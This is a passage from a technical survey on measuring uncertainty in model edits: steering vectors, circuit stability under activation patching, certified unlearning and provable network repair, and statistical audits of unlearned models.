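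| Comparison direction | Effect that 95% of directions stayed below | Directions that beat the steering vector | Spread of cosines with the steering vector (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random in all dimensions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 |
| Random within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 |
| Average of the same pairs with signs flipped at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 |

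In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any given direction. If a steering vector outperforms random vectors, its direction matters, but many other directions taken from real activations might outperform them too. The larger effects in the second row also suggest that sampling error, which lies in similar directions, can have a larger effect than a random perturbation.

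The sign-flipped vectors are a harder test partly because some of them still point in much the same direction as the steering vector. Flipping signs at random shortens the average, and restoring its strength magnifies whatever is left of the original direction. A quarter of these vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the steering vector, and the four that outperformed it all had cosines above 0.8. If the steering vector narrowly fails to beat this control, that is weak evidence that it is unspecific. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines with the result.

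The average gain was 4.23, but the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, so at least seven prompts had effects substantially in the wrong direction.

Comparing a steering vector with random vectors cannot show whether it acts on the behaviour or on the answer format. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measured standardized effects relative to random vectors and obtained 4.94 with the original answer labels but 0.00 with the labels reversed. The results were almost the same across five draws of random vectors, so a test using only the original labels would have shown a large, stable effect.

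### A procedure for reporting a steering vector

The following steps cover both kinds of uncertainty:

1. Set aside test prompts that play no part in computing the vector or in choosing the layer and strength. Vary the answer labels among them.
2. Estimate the cosine with the true direction by splitting the pairs in half. Then resample the pairs with replacement about 200 times and recompute the vector each time.
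3. Apply the original vector and the resampled ones to the test prompts, and record each prompt's change from the unsteered model.
4. Report the average change and the share of prompts that moved the wrong way, each with an interval.
5. Repeat the test with at least 99 random vectors of the same length, and report how many had a larger effect.

With 500 test prompts, this takes about 150,000 runs of the model. For multiple-choice questions, each run is a single pass through the network.

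Suppose the original vector comes from 250 pairs, and its effects on 500 prompts have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0. The standard error from the choice of prompts is 0.09. If the average effects of the resampled vectors have a standard deviation of 0.06, the combined standard error is 0.11. The interval for this particular vector is 0.82 to 1.18, which includes only the error from the choice of prompts. The interval for the same method applied to newly collected pairs includes both errors and is 0.79 to 1.21. If the vector had the wrong effect on 155 prompts, that share is 31%, with an interval of about 27% to 35%.

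The resampled vectors also help explain those 155 prompts. If nearly all the vectors push a prompt the wrong way, sampling error is not the cause, and collecting more pairs will not help. If only about half do, more pairs may show which way the effect goes.

### Steering with intervals and guarantees

Raj's study comes close to this standard. It covered seven behaviours in four models, chose the steering layer and strength on validation data, and then tested them unchanged on new questions. Across 109 settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144). The gain on the validation data was 0.125, so choosing the best settings there had barely inflated the estimate.

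Raj also set a limit on how much steering could reduce accuracy on three general benchmarks. A setting passed if the lower 95% confidence bound on its change in accuracy stayed within the limit on new questions and its effect on behaviour was still clearly positive. With a limit of 3 percentage points, 40 of 55 settings passed, but with a limit of 1 point only 9 of 24 did. Raj notes that the low pass rate may partly reflect the sample size. If steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, equally often in each direction, the lower bound is about 1 point below zero, so a harmless vector could easily fail the 1-point limit.

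The intervals apply to multiple-choice questions, and the steering effects did not always carry over to free text. An AI judge rated the unsteered models' hallucination at 1.86 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the score to about 2.08.

A guarantee for individual inputs is also possible. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) steers a robot's control model by changing its verbal instructions, but only when a learned score of the predicted benefit exceeds a threshold. The method sorts m calibration cases in which steering did harm from lowest to highest score, and sets the threshold at the score in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 39 harmful cases and α = 10%, the threshold is the 36th lowest score, and a new harmful case has at most a 10% chance of scoring above it, provided it comes from the same population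 as the calibration cases. At this α, the rule never permits steering if there are fewer than nine harmful calibration cases.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the operator steers, so it should also work for steering vectors if "harmful" means that the input moves the wrong way. The 10% is the share of harmful inputs that the rule lets through, not the share of steered inputs that are harmful. If a third of inputs are harmful and the rule lets through 10% of those and 40% of the rest, about 11% of the steered inputs will still move the wrong way.

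### Circuits found by activation patching

Activation patching involves a similar average. To find a circuit, researchers score every edge (a connection between two components of the network) by replacing the signal it carries with the signal from an altered prompt. They average each edge's scores over many prompts and keep the edges that matter most. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated this search on 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts, for three standard language tasks and three models. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either.

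The mean overlap was 0.561, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.335. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 0.8 to call a circuit stable, which corresponds to sharing 89% of edges.

The instability starts with variation between individual prompts. In GPT-2 small, the only model for which Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With the faster approximation that most circuit searches use, which estimates the effect of a replacement from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The average over many prompts can still be reliable. With 100 prompts, a coefficient of variation of 0.5 gives the average a relative standard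 error of 5%, and a coefficient of 1 gives 10%. But the search must include or exclude each edge, so a small change in score can move an edge near the cutoff into or out of the circuit. Méloux and colleagues accept that a few borderline edges could explain some of their results.

The figure of 0.561 may also be too low. Newly generated datasets gave a mean overlap of 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. For a simple average, bootstrap samples and new samples of the same size should vary about equally, so something else must explain part of the gap. Circuits were less stable in the two Llama models with about a billion parameters than in the much smaller GPT-2. This is limited evidence about the effect of size, since the models also differ in architecture and training.

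The choice of method can matter even more than the data. On a task of completing a date range with a later year, seven variants of the search found circuits of 10 to 33 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Six of these circuits reproduced the full model's answers about equally well, with errors on 19% or 20% of prompts, but two of those six had an overlap below 0.1 with the most typical of the seven. Good performance therefore does not show that a circuit is the only possible explanation of the behaviour.

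This matters to an editor who uses a circuit to choose which weights to change. Suppose the edit targets three edges, each with an independent 72% chance of appearing in the circuit from another resample. All three would then appear together only 37% of the time. The editor can improve the odds by counting how often each edge appears across the resamples and targeting those that almost always do. The strongest edges are probably much more stable than the average edge.

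The stability of an edge does not determine whether editing it will work, so the editor has to measure the effect of the edit directly. The test prompts should be different from those used to find the circuit, because the highest-scoring edges rank highly partly by chance. If the claim is about the method, the editor should search for the circuit again in each bootstrap repetition before making the edit. Comparing the results with edits of the same size at randomly chosen edges would show whether the circuit helped to find a good place to edit.

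## Certifying that an edit did what was claimed

A certificate is a mathematical proof, whereas the intervals in the earlier sections rest on approximations or repeated runs. An unlearning certificate proves a limit on how well anyone can distinguish the edited model from one trained without the forget set. A behavioural certificate proves that the edited model's output has a stated property on every input in a region.

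### A limit on what a tester can detect

Let U be the edited model and R a reference model that never used the forget set. Both are random because the procedure adds noise. The procedure has a certificate with limits ε and δ if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr(U in S) ≤ e^ε Pr(R in S) + δ,

and if the same holds with U and R exchanged. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, adapt this definition from differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect a published result.

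Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, explain the definition as a test. Someone receives a model and has to decide whether it is an edited one. If S contains the models for which the tester answers "edited", then Pr(R in S) is the false-alarm rate and Pr(U in S) is the detection rate. The certificate therefore means that

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ.

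With ε = 1 and 5% false alarms, the limit is about 14%, compared with 5% for random guessing. Swapping U and R gives a second limit, which matters when ε is large. The table shows the lower of the two limits for δ = 0.00001.

| ε | Highest detection rate with 1% false alarms | With 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 36.9% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 95.3% |
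| 10 | 99.996% | 99.996% |

An ε of 10 permits almost perfect detection, so it is worthless as a guarantee.

The limit applies to every tester, including one who knows the forget set or trains the model further before deciding, so it helps against the recovery procedures that undid some of the unlearning in *SoK*. When ε is 1, a procedure that restores the forgotten ability in 1% of reference models can restore it in at most 2.7% of edited ones. Zhang and colleagues prove a related bound on how much a limited change to the weights can recover from a certified model.

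For the reference model, Koloskova and colleagues mostly use a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure as the edited one. If the noise ruins both models equally, the certificate still holds. Replacing every model with random weights would even achieve ε = 0. Dolgova and Stich (2026) point out in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* that the guarantee covers indistinguishability but not usefulness. It is also a property of the procedure, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting one finished model.

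### Certified removal

The method called certified removal dates from 2019 and applies to linear classifiers such as logistic regression. It has four steps:

1. Before training, the owner draws a secret random vector b, whose entries are normal with standard deviation σ, and adds bᵀθ to the loss. The loss also includes a penalty on large weights.
2. When someone withdraws a record, the owner applies the Newton update.
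3. The owner calculates an upper bound on the length of the gradient r that remains after the update. It would be zero if the loss were a parabola.
4. The owner adds this bound to a running total and retrains from scratch, with a new b, once the total exceeds a budget.

The random vector b hides the gradient r that remains after the update. At the minimum of the retained loss with b included, the gradient would be zero. Because it is r instead, the edited model is the exact minimum for a slightly different random vector, b − r. A tester would have to detect this shift, which is difficult if r is short compared with σ.

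The proof holds as long as the total remaining gradient is at most σε/c, where δ = 1.5e^(−c²/2). For δ = 0.00001, c is about 4.9, so with σ = 1 and ε = 1 the limit is about 0.205. If each removal adds at most 0.002, the owner can process 102 removals before having to retrain.

Removing one of N records leaves a gradient roughly proportional to 1/N. Removing m records in one step can leave a gradient proportional to m²/N, because the step length and the change in curvature both grow with m. Removing the records one at a time uses less of the budget but takes more computation. A larger σ allows more removals before the budget runs out, but it moves the model away from the best fit even if no record is removed.

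Later versions add the noise to the finished parameters instead of the training loss. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) note in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* that in both versions the Newton correction is exact only at the minimum. If training stops early, the leftover error weakens the certificate and can make it useless.

### How the noise widens an interval

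Suppose a proof shows that the edited parameters are within a distance Δ of the retrained ones. The usual way to hide a difference of this size is the Gaussian mechanism, which adds normal noise to each parameter with standard deviation

σ = Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

With Δ = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise standard deviation σ is 0.048. In the least-squares simulation, an edited coefficient had a standard error of about 0.008 from sampling and the edit, so σ is six times as large. The combined standard error is 0.049, and the 95% interval widens from ±0.016 to ±0.096. The owner knows σ and can easily include the noise in the interval. The narrower interval, which ignores the noise, would have a coverage of only 25%.

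The assumed distance of 0.01 is too small for that simulation. With a 10% subsample, the edited and retrained parameters typically differ by about 0.025 over all 50 coefficients. Hiding this difference would take noise of at least 0.12 per coefficient. With the full retained data, the Newton step is exact for least squares, so no noise is needed.

Reducing the distance is therefore usually the best way to reduce the noise. Cutting the noise to a tenth of the sampling error would require reducing Δ from 0.01 to about 0.00017. Near the minimum of a smooth convex loss, each Newton step roughly squares the error, so one or two more steps could be enough, though each requires all the retained data. Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, prove that for logistic regression and similar models, the number of steps grows only with the logarithm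 of the accuracy required.

A more careful calculation also helps. The formula for σ is a convenient overestimate. If μ = Δ/σ, and Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, the exact relation is

δ = Q(ε/μ − μ/2) − e^ε Q(ε/μ + μ/2).

Solving it for the same ε and δ gives noise of 0.037 instead of 0.048, with no loss of protection.

A large number of parameters is a harder problem, because noise of standard deviation σ in each of p parameters has a total length of about σ√p. With σ = 0.048, that is 0.34 for 50 parameters and 48 for a million, although the difference it hides is only 0.01. Doikov and Koloskova's error bound grows in the same way. They add less noise in directions where the retained data determine the parameters well. Predictions are most sensitive to changes in those directions, so this protects accuracy better than adding equal noise in every direction.

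### When there are as many parameters as records

Early proofs assumed that the curvature of each record's loss lies between two fixed positive limits. Pandey and colleagues show that this assumption fails when the number of parameters p is comparable to the number of records n, even for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Keeping the curvature below the upper limit requires scaling down the features. The only guaranteed minimum curvature then comes from each record's share of the penalty, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

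Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime*, replace these assumptions with bounds that hold for nearly all datasets. They find that keeping predictions accurate takes two Newton steps, not one, even when only a single record is removed. In their experiments, full retraining took 4 to 20 Newton steps, so one or two steps reduced the computation by roughly 50% to 90%.

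Pandey and colleagues find that one Newton step is enough for the same kind of model because they use Gaussian noise. Zou and colleagues require δ = 0 and use noise whose density falls exponentially with its length. To hide a distance Δ with ε = 1 in a model with p parameters, this noise has a typical length of pΔ, while Gaussian noise with δ = 0.00001 needs a length of only about 4.84√p Δ. With 10,000 parameters, the lengths are 10,000Δ and 484Δ. Zou and colleagues' second Newton step makes Δ small enough to compensate for the longer noise.

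Pandey and colleagues' result covers small removal requests. The number of removed records has to grow more slowly than the fourth root of the dataset size n, which is 10 when n is 10,000.

Their certificate also uses a different scale for ε, which is the μ that Panda and colleagues used to measure influence. With 5% false alarms, an ε of 1 on this scale allows 26% detection, compared with 14% under the usual definition. With δ = 0.00001, the same value corresponds to a usual ε of about 4.4. Anyone comparing certificates has to check which definition each one uses.

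### Noisy fine-tuning for networks

These proofs need a convex loss, so none of them applies to a deep network. Koloskova and colleagues give a procedure that works for any loss. They first scale the trained weights down to length C₀ if they are longer. They then fine-tune on the retained data, clipping each gradient to length at most C₁ and adding Gaussian noise at every step. Two runs that start from different models begin at most 2C₀ apart, and with learning rate γ, the gradients can add at most 2γC₁ to that distance in each step. The noise gradually hides the difference. Once the noisy steps have reached the target ε and δ, ordinary fine-tuning can restore lost performance without affecting the certificate.

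Spreading the noise over many steps makes a large difference. In one of the paper's settings, C₀ = 20, adding all the noise at once would require a standard deviation of 194 per parameter.

They tested networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, forgetting a random tenth of the data with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. On CIFAR-10, the larger network reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data and 50% after 23, compared with 18 and 30 passes for retraining. Both accuracies are low for CIFAR-10. With a small trainable part on top of a frozen, pretrained network, accuracy reached 85%, but the method took only 10% less time than retraining.

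Dolgova and Stich give a reason to doubt that such savings come from the original model. Their proof covers every starting point within the length limit, including random weights. If the procedure fails to reach some accuracy in 10% of runs from the trained model, it can fail in at most about 27% of runs from random weights, so it would also be a fast way to train from scratch. This guarantee applies to the whole procedure, including the ordinary fine-tuning at the end. The faster progress in the CIFAR-10 experiment therefore probably comes from a better starting point than the usual random initial weights.

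In the published settings for one CIFAR-10 run, each noisy step subtracts half of the current weights as well as the gradient. After 30 steps, the contribution of the original weights has shrunk to about a billionth of its initial size.

In larger networks, the noise can do lasting damage. When Dolgova and Stich applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. One of the two changes they propose is to divide the parameter space into orthogonal blocks and add noise to one block at a time. With ten equal blocks, the noise vector added at each step is about a third as long.

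The other change replaces the worst-case distance 2C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. In an experiment on forgetting one class of CIFAR-10, block-wise fine-tuning reached a test accuracy of 83.4% in 0.85 minutes, while retraining reached 86.1% in 46 minutes.

The smaller distance weakens the guarantee. Dolgova and Stich estimated it from ten pairs of training runs that shared their seeds and data order. If they had used the largest of the ten distances as the bound, the distance for a new pair from the same population would exceed it with probability 1/11, or 9%. This probability must be added to δ, so a δ of 0.00001 means little on its own. Getting the total near 0.00001 this way would take about 100,000 pairs. Dolgova and Stich therefore treat the distance as a condition of the certificate. If later runs show that it was too small, the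 owner can recalculate ε for the same edited model without repeating the edit.

### Noise that depends on the request

A worst-case certificate requires the same amount of noise no matter whose record is removed, although most records have little influence. Suppose the owner of the hundred measurements adds noise to the old average instead of updating it. Removing a measurement of 8.0 would move the average from 5.0 to 4.97, and hiding this shift with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 requires noise of 0.15. Noise of 0.005 is enough to hide the removal of a measurement of 5.1.

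Benarroch and colleagues turn this into a certificate for gradient descent on smooth convex losses. During training, they record how far each example's gradient moves the parameters at every step, accounting for how later steps shrink the effect, which requires storing one number per example. After a deletion request, they run some noisy steps on the retained data, with noise proportional to the deleted example's number. In experiments on predicting depth from images, the noise needed for the same certificate varied by about a factor of ten between examples.

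The guarantee applies to one fixed request. It does not directly cover a series of requests, or a tester trying to find out which of two people withdrew. The amount of noise also reveals something about the withdrawn record, and Benarroch and colleagues account for this in a separate calculation.

Better calibration cannot remove the basic statistical cost. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, consider the worst possible request to remove up to m of n records from a model with d parameters. Leaving out constants, they show that the lowest achievable excess loss is

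1/n + (m/n)² e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

The first term is the ordinary sampling error. The error formula for retraining is the same but lacks the exponential factor. With 50 parameters and ε = 1, this factor is 0.96, so even the best method can be only slightly more accurate than retraining. At ε = 50 the factor is 0.15, but a certificate with ε that large protects no one. The main reason to accept a certified edit at a useful ε is therefore to save computation.

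According to Regehr and colleagues, a single Newton step with noise adds another term, d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴). This term exceeds the retraining penalty once the number of removals, m, is greater than εn/d. With n = 21,000 records, d = 50 parameters and ε = 1, this happens at about 420 removals, though that is a rough guide because the constants are missing.

### What closeness to retraining leaves open

Even a perfect unlearning certificate, with ε and δ both zero, guarantees only that the edited model is equivalent to one trained without the forget set. A model trained that way may still have the ability the editor wanted to remove.

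The Chinese company Moonshot left cyberattack-related material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model released in October 2026. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained with the material solved 90.5% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Even after perfectly unlearning the material, the second version would presumably still have solved about 81%.

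Both versions built on the earlier Kimi K3, which may have learned from similar material, so the comparison is not a clean example of retraining. But Kimi K3 solved only 33.3% of the tasks. Further training raised the score by 57 points with the material and by 48 points without it, so most of the improvement did not depend on the material. General programming skill is a likely explanation.

Certifying that an ability is gone or a fault is repaired therefore requires a proof about the model's behaviour.

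### Proving that a repair works on every input

A test set contains a finite number of inputs, so it can miss faults elsewhere in a continuous range. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) defines a patch as a change to a network's weights that makes the network map every input in a chosen region to an allowed region of outputs.

The small network from the discussion of symmetry shows how a finite calculation can prove this. Its output is 2x for positive x and −3x for negative x. Suppose the output must not exceed 1 for any x between −0.5 and 1. The original network breaks this rule at both ends, with outputs of 1.5 and 2. Changing the outgoing weights from 2 and 3 to 1 and 2 gives outputs of 1 at −0.5, 0 at 0, and 1 at 1. The function is a straight line between each neighboring pair of points, so these three calculations prove that the output stays at or below 1 for every x in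 the range.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) generalises this argument to networks made of linear pieces. A linear function sends a region with flat sides into an allowed region of the same kind if and only if it sends all the corners there. The method therefore divides the input region along the borders between the linear pieces and repairs the network at every corner. The borders must not move during the repair, so the method keeps one copy of the weights fixed to determine which piece an input belongs to, and changes a second copy that determines the output. The main difficulty is that the number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of inputs and units.

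Other methods use bounds instead of listing every piece. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) trains small extra networks to stop an image classifier from changing its answer when someone slightly alters the image. For each wrong class, a verification program calculates an upper bound on how far that class's score could exceed the right class's under any permitted alteration. Training lowers these bounds, and once none is above zero, the repair is proved for that image and every permitted alteration of it. If a bound stays above zero, the repair may still work, because the bound may be too loose.

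In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (October 2026) extend such proofs to removing a skill. They represent a skill by one output of the network, which is positive when the skill is active. An edit removes the skill if this output is zero or negative for every input in the region. A separate proof shows that another skill survives. The edit can switch off units, set weights to zero or add a steering vector, which they treat as a change in the biases.

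For networks made of linear pieces, a program called a solver searches a region for an input that violates the claim. If the solver establishes that no such input exists, the claim is proved for that region. Enlarging the region then shows how far the guarantee extends, and about 12 queries locate the limit to within a thousandth of the range tested.

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds every result. In these networks, the rounding error is around 10⁻¹³. Uddin and colleagues prove their main claims with a margin of at least 10⁻⁹ so that the claims also hold for the running program.

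The exact method cannot handle the softmax and normalisation steps in a standard transformer. For a small transformer with these steps, Uddin and colleagues calculate bounds layer by layer, which allowed about nine times as many input dimensions to vary as the exact solver could handle. The networks are still far smaller than a working language model, and the regions lie in the space of embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model.

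Uddin and colleagues also prove that a finite set of test inputs cannot certify the removal of a skill, even if the tester chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers. Between any two neighbouring test points, three extra units can create a narrow bump that restores the skill. In a network with two inputs, an edit passed tests on a grid of 40,401 points and on 300 random inputs, but the solver then found the skill in a band 0.0006 wide.

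Such gaps can also arise in ordinary training. Uddin and colleagues searched 80 trained networks for each number of inputs. They found no gaps in networks with two or three inputs, but found three gaps in networks with four or five. Each gap covered less than 1.5 millionths of the input space.

The theorem does not apply to testers who choose inputs at random. But such a tester would need about two million inputs to have a 95% chance of hitting a gap of 1.5 millionths. An attacker who can search for the gap may need far fewer.

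*BlockCert* (2025) offers a weaker but more scalable certificate. It could bound how far an edit moves a language model's outputs on a fixed set of prompts. Uddin and colleagues object that the size of a change does not determine its effect. An edit can change the outputs a lot without removing the unwanted skill, or damage a useful skill while changing them only slightly.

Every behavioural proof also needs an exact definition of the behaviour. "The output never exceeds 1" is exact enough for a solver, but nobody has a formula that separates harmful hacking advice from ordinary help with programming. An editor can measure how often an ability such as the one in Moonshot's test appears, but cannot yet prove that it is gone.

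## Auditing an unlearned model with statistical tests

A certificate limits how well any tester could tell an edited model from a retrained one. In an audit, someone builds a particular tester and measures how often it succeeds. If it succeeds more often than the claim of unlearning allows, the claim is false. Otherwise, either the unlearning worked or the tester was too weak to detect the difference.

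### Comparing many edited models with many retrained ones

Every training seed gives a different model, so the auditor produces many unlearned models and many models retrained without the forgotten data. The auditor then reduces each model to a number, such as its loss on a forgotten example, and tests how well that number separates the two groups. This requires the training code and data. An outsider who has only one unlearned model can compare it with retrained models, but needs at least 19 of them to reach a p-value of 0.05, even if the unlearned model gives the most extreme result.

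Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, describe U-LiRA, which they consider the strongest of the earlier tests. It adapts a membership inference attack, a method of guessing whether a model's training data included a given example. The practical version has five steps:

1. Train a number of models, each on a random half of the data.
2. From each trained model, make many edited models by unlearning a different random forget set each time.
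3. Set some of the edited models aside as targets. For each example, use the others to collect the outputs of models that unlearned it and of models that never saw it, and fit a normal curve to each group.
4. Take a target model and an example that it either unlearned or never saw, and guess which by checking which curve is higher at the model's output.
5. Calculate the share of correct guesses. After perfect unlearning it would be 50%.

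Georgiev and colleagues trained 50 models and unlearned 40 forget sets from each, for a total of 2,000 unlearning runs. In *Gone but Not Forgotten*, Grimes, Abidi and colleagues cite a related test with 256 models and 10,000 forget sets for each, or more than 2.5 million runs. They propose a weaker attack that needs only one run. In their early experiments, unlearning methods that resisted the simplest membership attacks did not always resist stronger ones.

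A ruined model can pass U-LiRA. Georgiev and colleagues describe an unlearning method whose models always output the same value, say 7. The auditor recognises 7 as the output of an edited model and guesses "unlearned" every time. This guess is right for all the forgotten examples and wrong for all the unseen ones, so the auditor's accuracy is 50%, which counts as nearly perfect unlearning. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, gradient ascent with too high a learning rate similarly brought U-LiRA's accuracy close to 50% while the model's own accuracy fell by about 20%.

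Their alternative, KLoM, compares edited models directly with retrained ones:

1. Train 100 models without the forget set.
2. Train another 100 on all the data, and unlearn the forget set from each.
3. For one example, record every model's margin, which measures how strongly it favours the correct answer.
4. Sort the margins of each group into a histogram with 20 bins, and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two histograms. This is the average, over the retrained models, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' shares in a bin.
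5. Repeat for other forgotten, retained and unseen examples, and report the average and the 95th percentile.

A score of 0 means that the histograms are identical, and the highest possible score is about 12. KLoM needs about 100 unlearning runs and 200 trained models, while U-LiRA needs 2,000 runs and 50 models. If training a model takes more than about 13 times as much compute as unlearning, U-LiRA needs less compute to test a single forget set. But KLoM can test a particular request, such as a request to remove all the records from one hospital, while U-LiRA uses random forget sets.

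The histograms cover margins from −100 to 100, so 20 equal bins would each be ten units wide. A model that always produced a margin of 7 would then get a perfect score on any example whose retrained margins all lie between 0 and 10. Small samples can have the opposite effect and make good unlearning score worse than it should. If one retrained model in 100 falls into a bin with no edited models, that alone adds 0.07 to the score. Comparing two groups of retrained models would show what score perfect unlearning gets.

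### The largest epsilon that an audit can show

An auditor can turn error rates into a lower bound on ε. The limit on detection from the previous section rearranges to

ε ≥ ln((detection rate − δ) / false-alarm rate).

An auditor who observes no false alarms cannot put zero into this formula, because the true rate may be slightly higher. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 97.5% upper confidence bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

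q = 1 − 0.025^(1/n) ≈ 3.7/n.

Even an auditor who detects every edited model can therefore show an ε of at most about ln(n/3.7). The table also allows for the same uncertainty in the detection rate, which matters only when n is small.

| Trials on each side, with no errors | Upper bound on each error rate | Largest ε the audit can show |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | None |
| 12 | 26% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.6% | 3.3 |
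| 1,000 | 0.37% | 5.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.0037% | 10.2 |

Twelve perfect trials on each side are enough to refute a claim that ε is 1, but refuting a claim that ε is 20 would take about 1.8 billion. This matters little for useful certificates, because their ε is small. When ε is large, however, auditors can learn almost nothing about how loose it is.

### An audit with many guesses per model

The ceiling applies to an auditor who makes one yes-or-no decision about each model. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, avoid it by having the auditor make many guesses about the same model. They divide the data that people might ask to remove into batches. In each run, they train a model on the retained data and a random half of the batches, then unlearn that half. The auditor sees the model's outputs and guesses which batches the model unlearned and which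 it never saw, and may skip doubtful ones.

After perfect unlearning, half of the guesses would be right on average. If a higher fraction are right, the auditor can use a theorem to compute a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence, for δ = 0. The auditor compares edited models with each other, so the audit needs no retrained models. If each edited model is within ε of a retrained model, two of them can differ by up to 2ε, so the auditor halves the computed bound.

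Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested several methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. These are the bounds for randomly chosen forget sets:

| Unlearning method | Batches | Runs | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified noisy fine-tuning, target ε of 100,000 | 6 batches of 750 images | 100 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning on retained data | 4,500 single images | 10 | 79.5 |
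| Fine-tuning on retained data only | 4,500 single images | 10 | 81.5 |
| Newton update with a little noise | 4,500 single images | 10 | 142.5 |

The Newton update's certificate holds only for convex losses, and the audit shows how badly it can fail in a network.

By the theorem, an ε of 142.5 corresponds to the auditor being right on only about 71% of 3,000 guesses. For a single image, 71% accuracy would imply an ε of about 0.9. The bound is much larger here because thousands of small leaks add up. It therefore does not indicate complete failure, and it is not comparable with an ε from a test on one record.

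This audit can also pass a model that performs badly. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues raised the noise in the Newton method from 0.001 to 0.01 per parameter, the bound fell from 142.5 to 0.20, but test accuracy fell from 51% to 19%. They also audited rewind-to-delete, a certified method that returns to an earlier checkpoint and continues training without the forget set. The bounds were small, but the proof requires a slow form of training that left the original model only about 4% accurate. That model had probably memorised little, which would leave the audit little to detect.

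### A weak auditor or a loose certificate

For noisy fine-tuning, the method of Koloskova and colleagues, the bound was zero for targets of 1, 10 and 100,000. This result is hard to interpret because either the method forgets far more than its certificate guarantees or the auditor failed to detect what remained.

The audit could not have contradicted a target ε of 10 or 100,000, whatever the models had retained. There are only 20 ways to choose three batches out of six, and even guessing correctly in all 100 runs would have shown an ε of about 3.2. The audit also used only the models' outputs, while the certificate's guarantee applies even to someone who can read the weights.

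But the bound was zero, not 3.2, so the auditor did little or no better than chance. The settings may explain this. With a target of 100,000, each noisy step shrinks the weights to a length of at most 0.225, then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each of the network's roughly 270,000 parameters. The noise has a length of about 0.5, so after one step it is more than twice as long as what remains of the trained weights. A tester who could read the weights at that moment might still find a trace by looking in the right direction, but one who sees only predictions, after more training on the retained data, probably could not. The certificate is probably very loose for the second tester.

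Experiments on small convex problems are easier to interpret because the auditor can read the parameters directly. Sarmasarkar and colleagues trained 50 models of each kind, fitted a normal distribution to the parameters of each group, and drew 200,000 test points from the two distributions. For output perturbation, which limits the length of the trained parameters and adds normal noise, the lower bound on ε was 0.39 at a target of 1, 4.4 at a target of 20, and 10.2 at a target of 100. For a Newton update on a cubic loss, the bound was 2.3 at a target of 100 and did not reach 10.2 until the target was 800. With 100,000 trials on each side, 10.2 is the highest bound the test can produce.

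The test points are draws from fitted curves, not separately trained models. With only the 50 real models on each side, the bound could be at most 2.6. Assuming a normal distribution is reasonable because the methods add normal noise, but 50 models per side give only an estimate of the distance between the curves. The bound of 4.4 could easily have been 3.5 or 5.5 with another set of models, and its confidence level does not account for this variation.

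The gap between 4.4 and 20 probably comes from the test. Suppose two normal curves are 4.5 standard deviations apart. An auditor who divides them at the midpoint is wrong 1.2% of the time on each side, which gives a measured ε of 4.4. By the exact formula for the Gaussian mechanism, the same curves have an ε of about 20 if δ is 0.01. A threshold further from the midpoint would show a larger ε but need many more trials. The true ε of output perturbation may therefore be as large as its certificate allows.

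In other cases the certificate is clearly loose. For the cubic loss, the edited and retrained parameters were never further apart than 22% of the distance the proof allows. For logistic regression, the largest distance was 0.003% of what the proof allows, so the noise was large enough to hide a distance more than 30,000 times the real one. The audit's lower bound there was zero.

### Tests that need no retrained model

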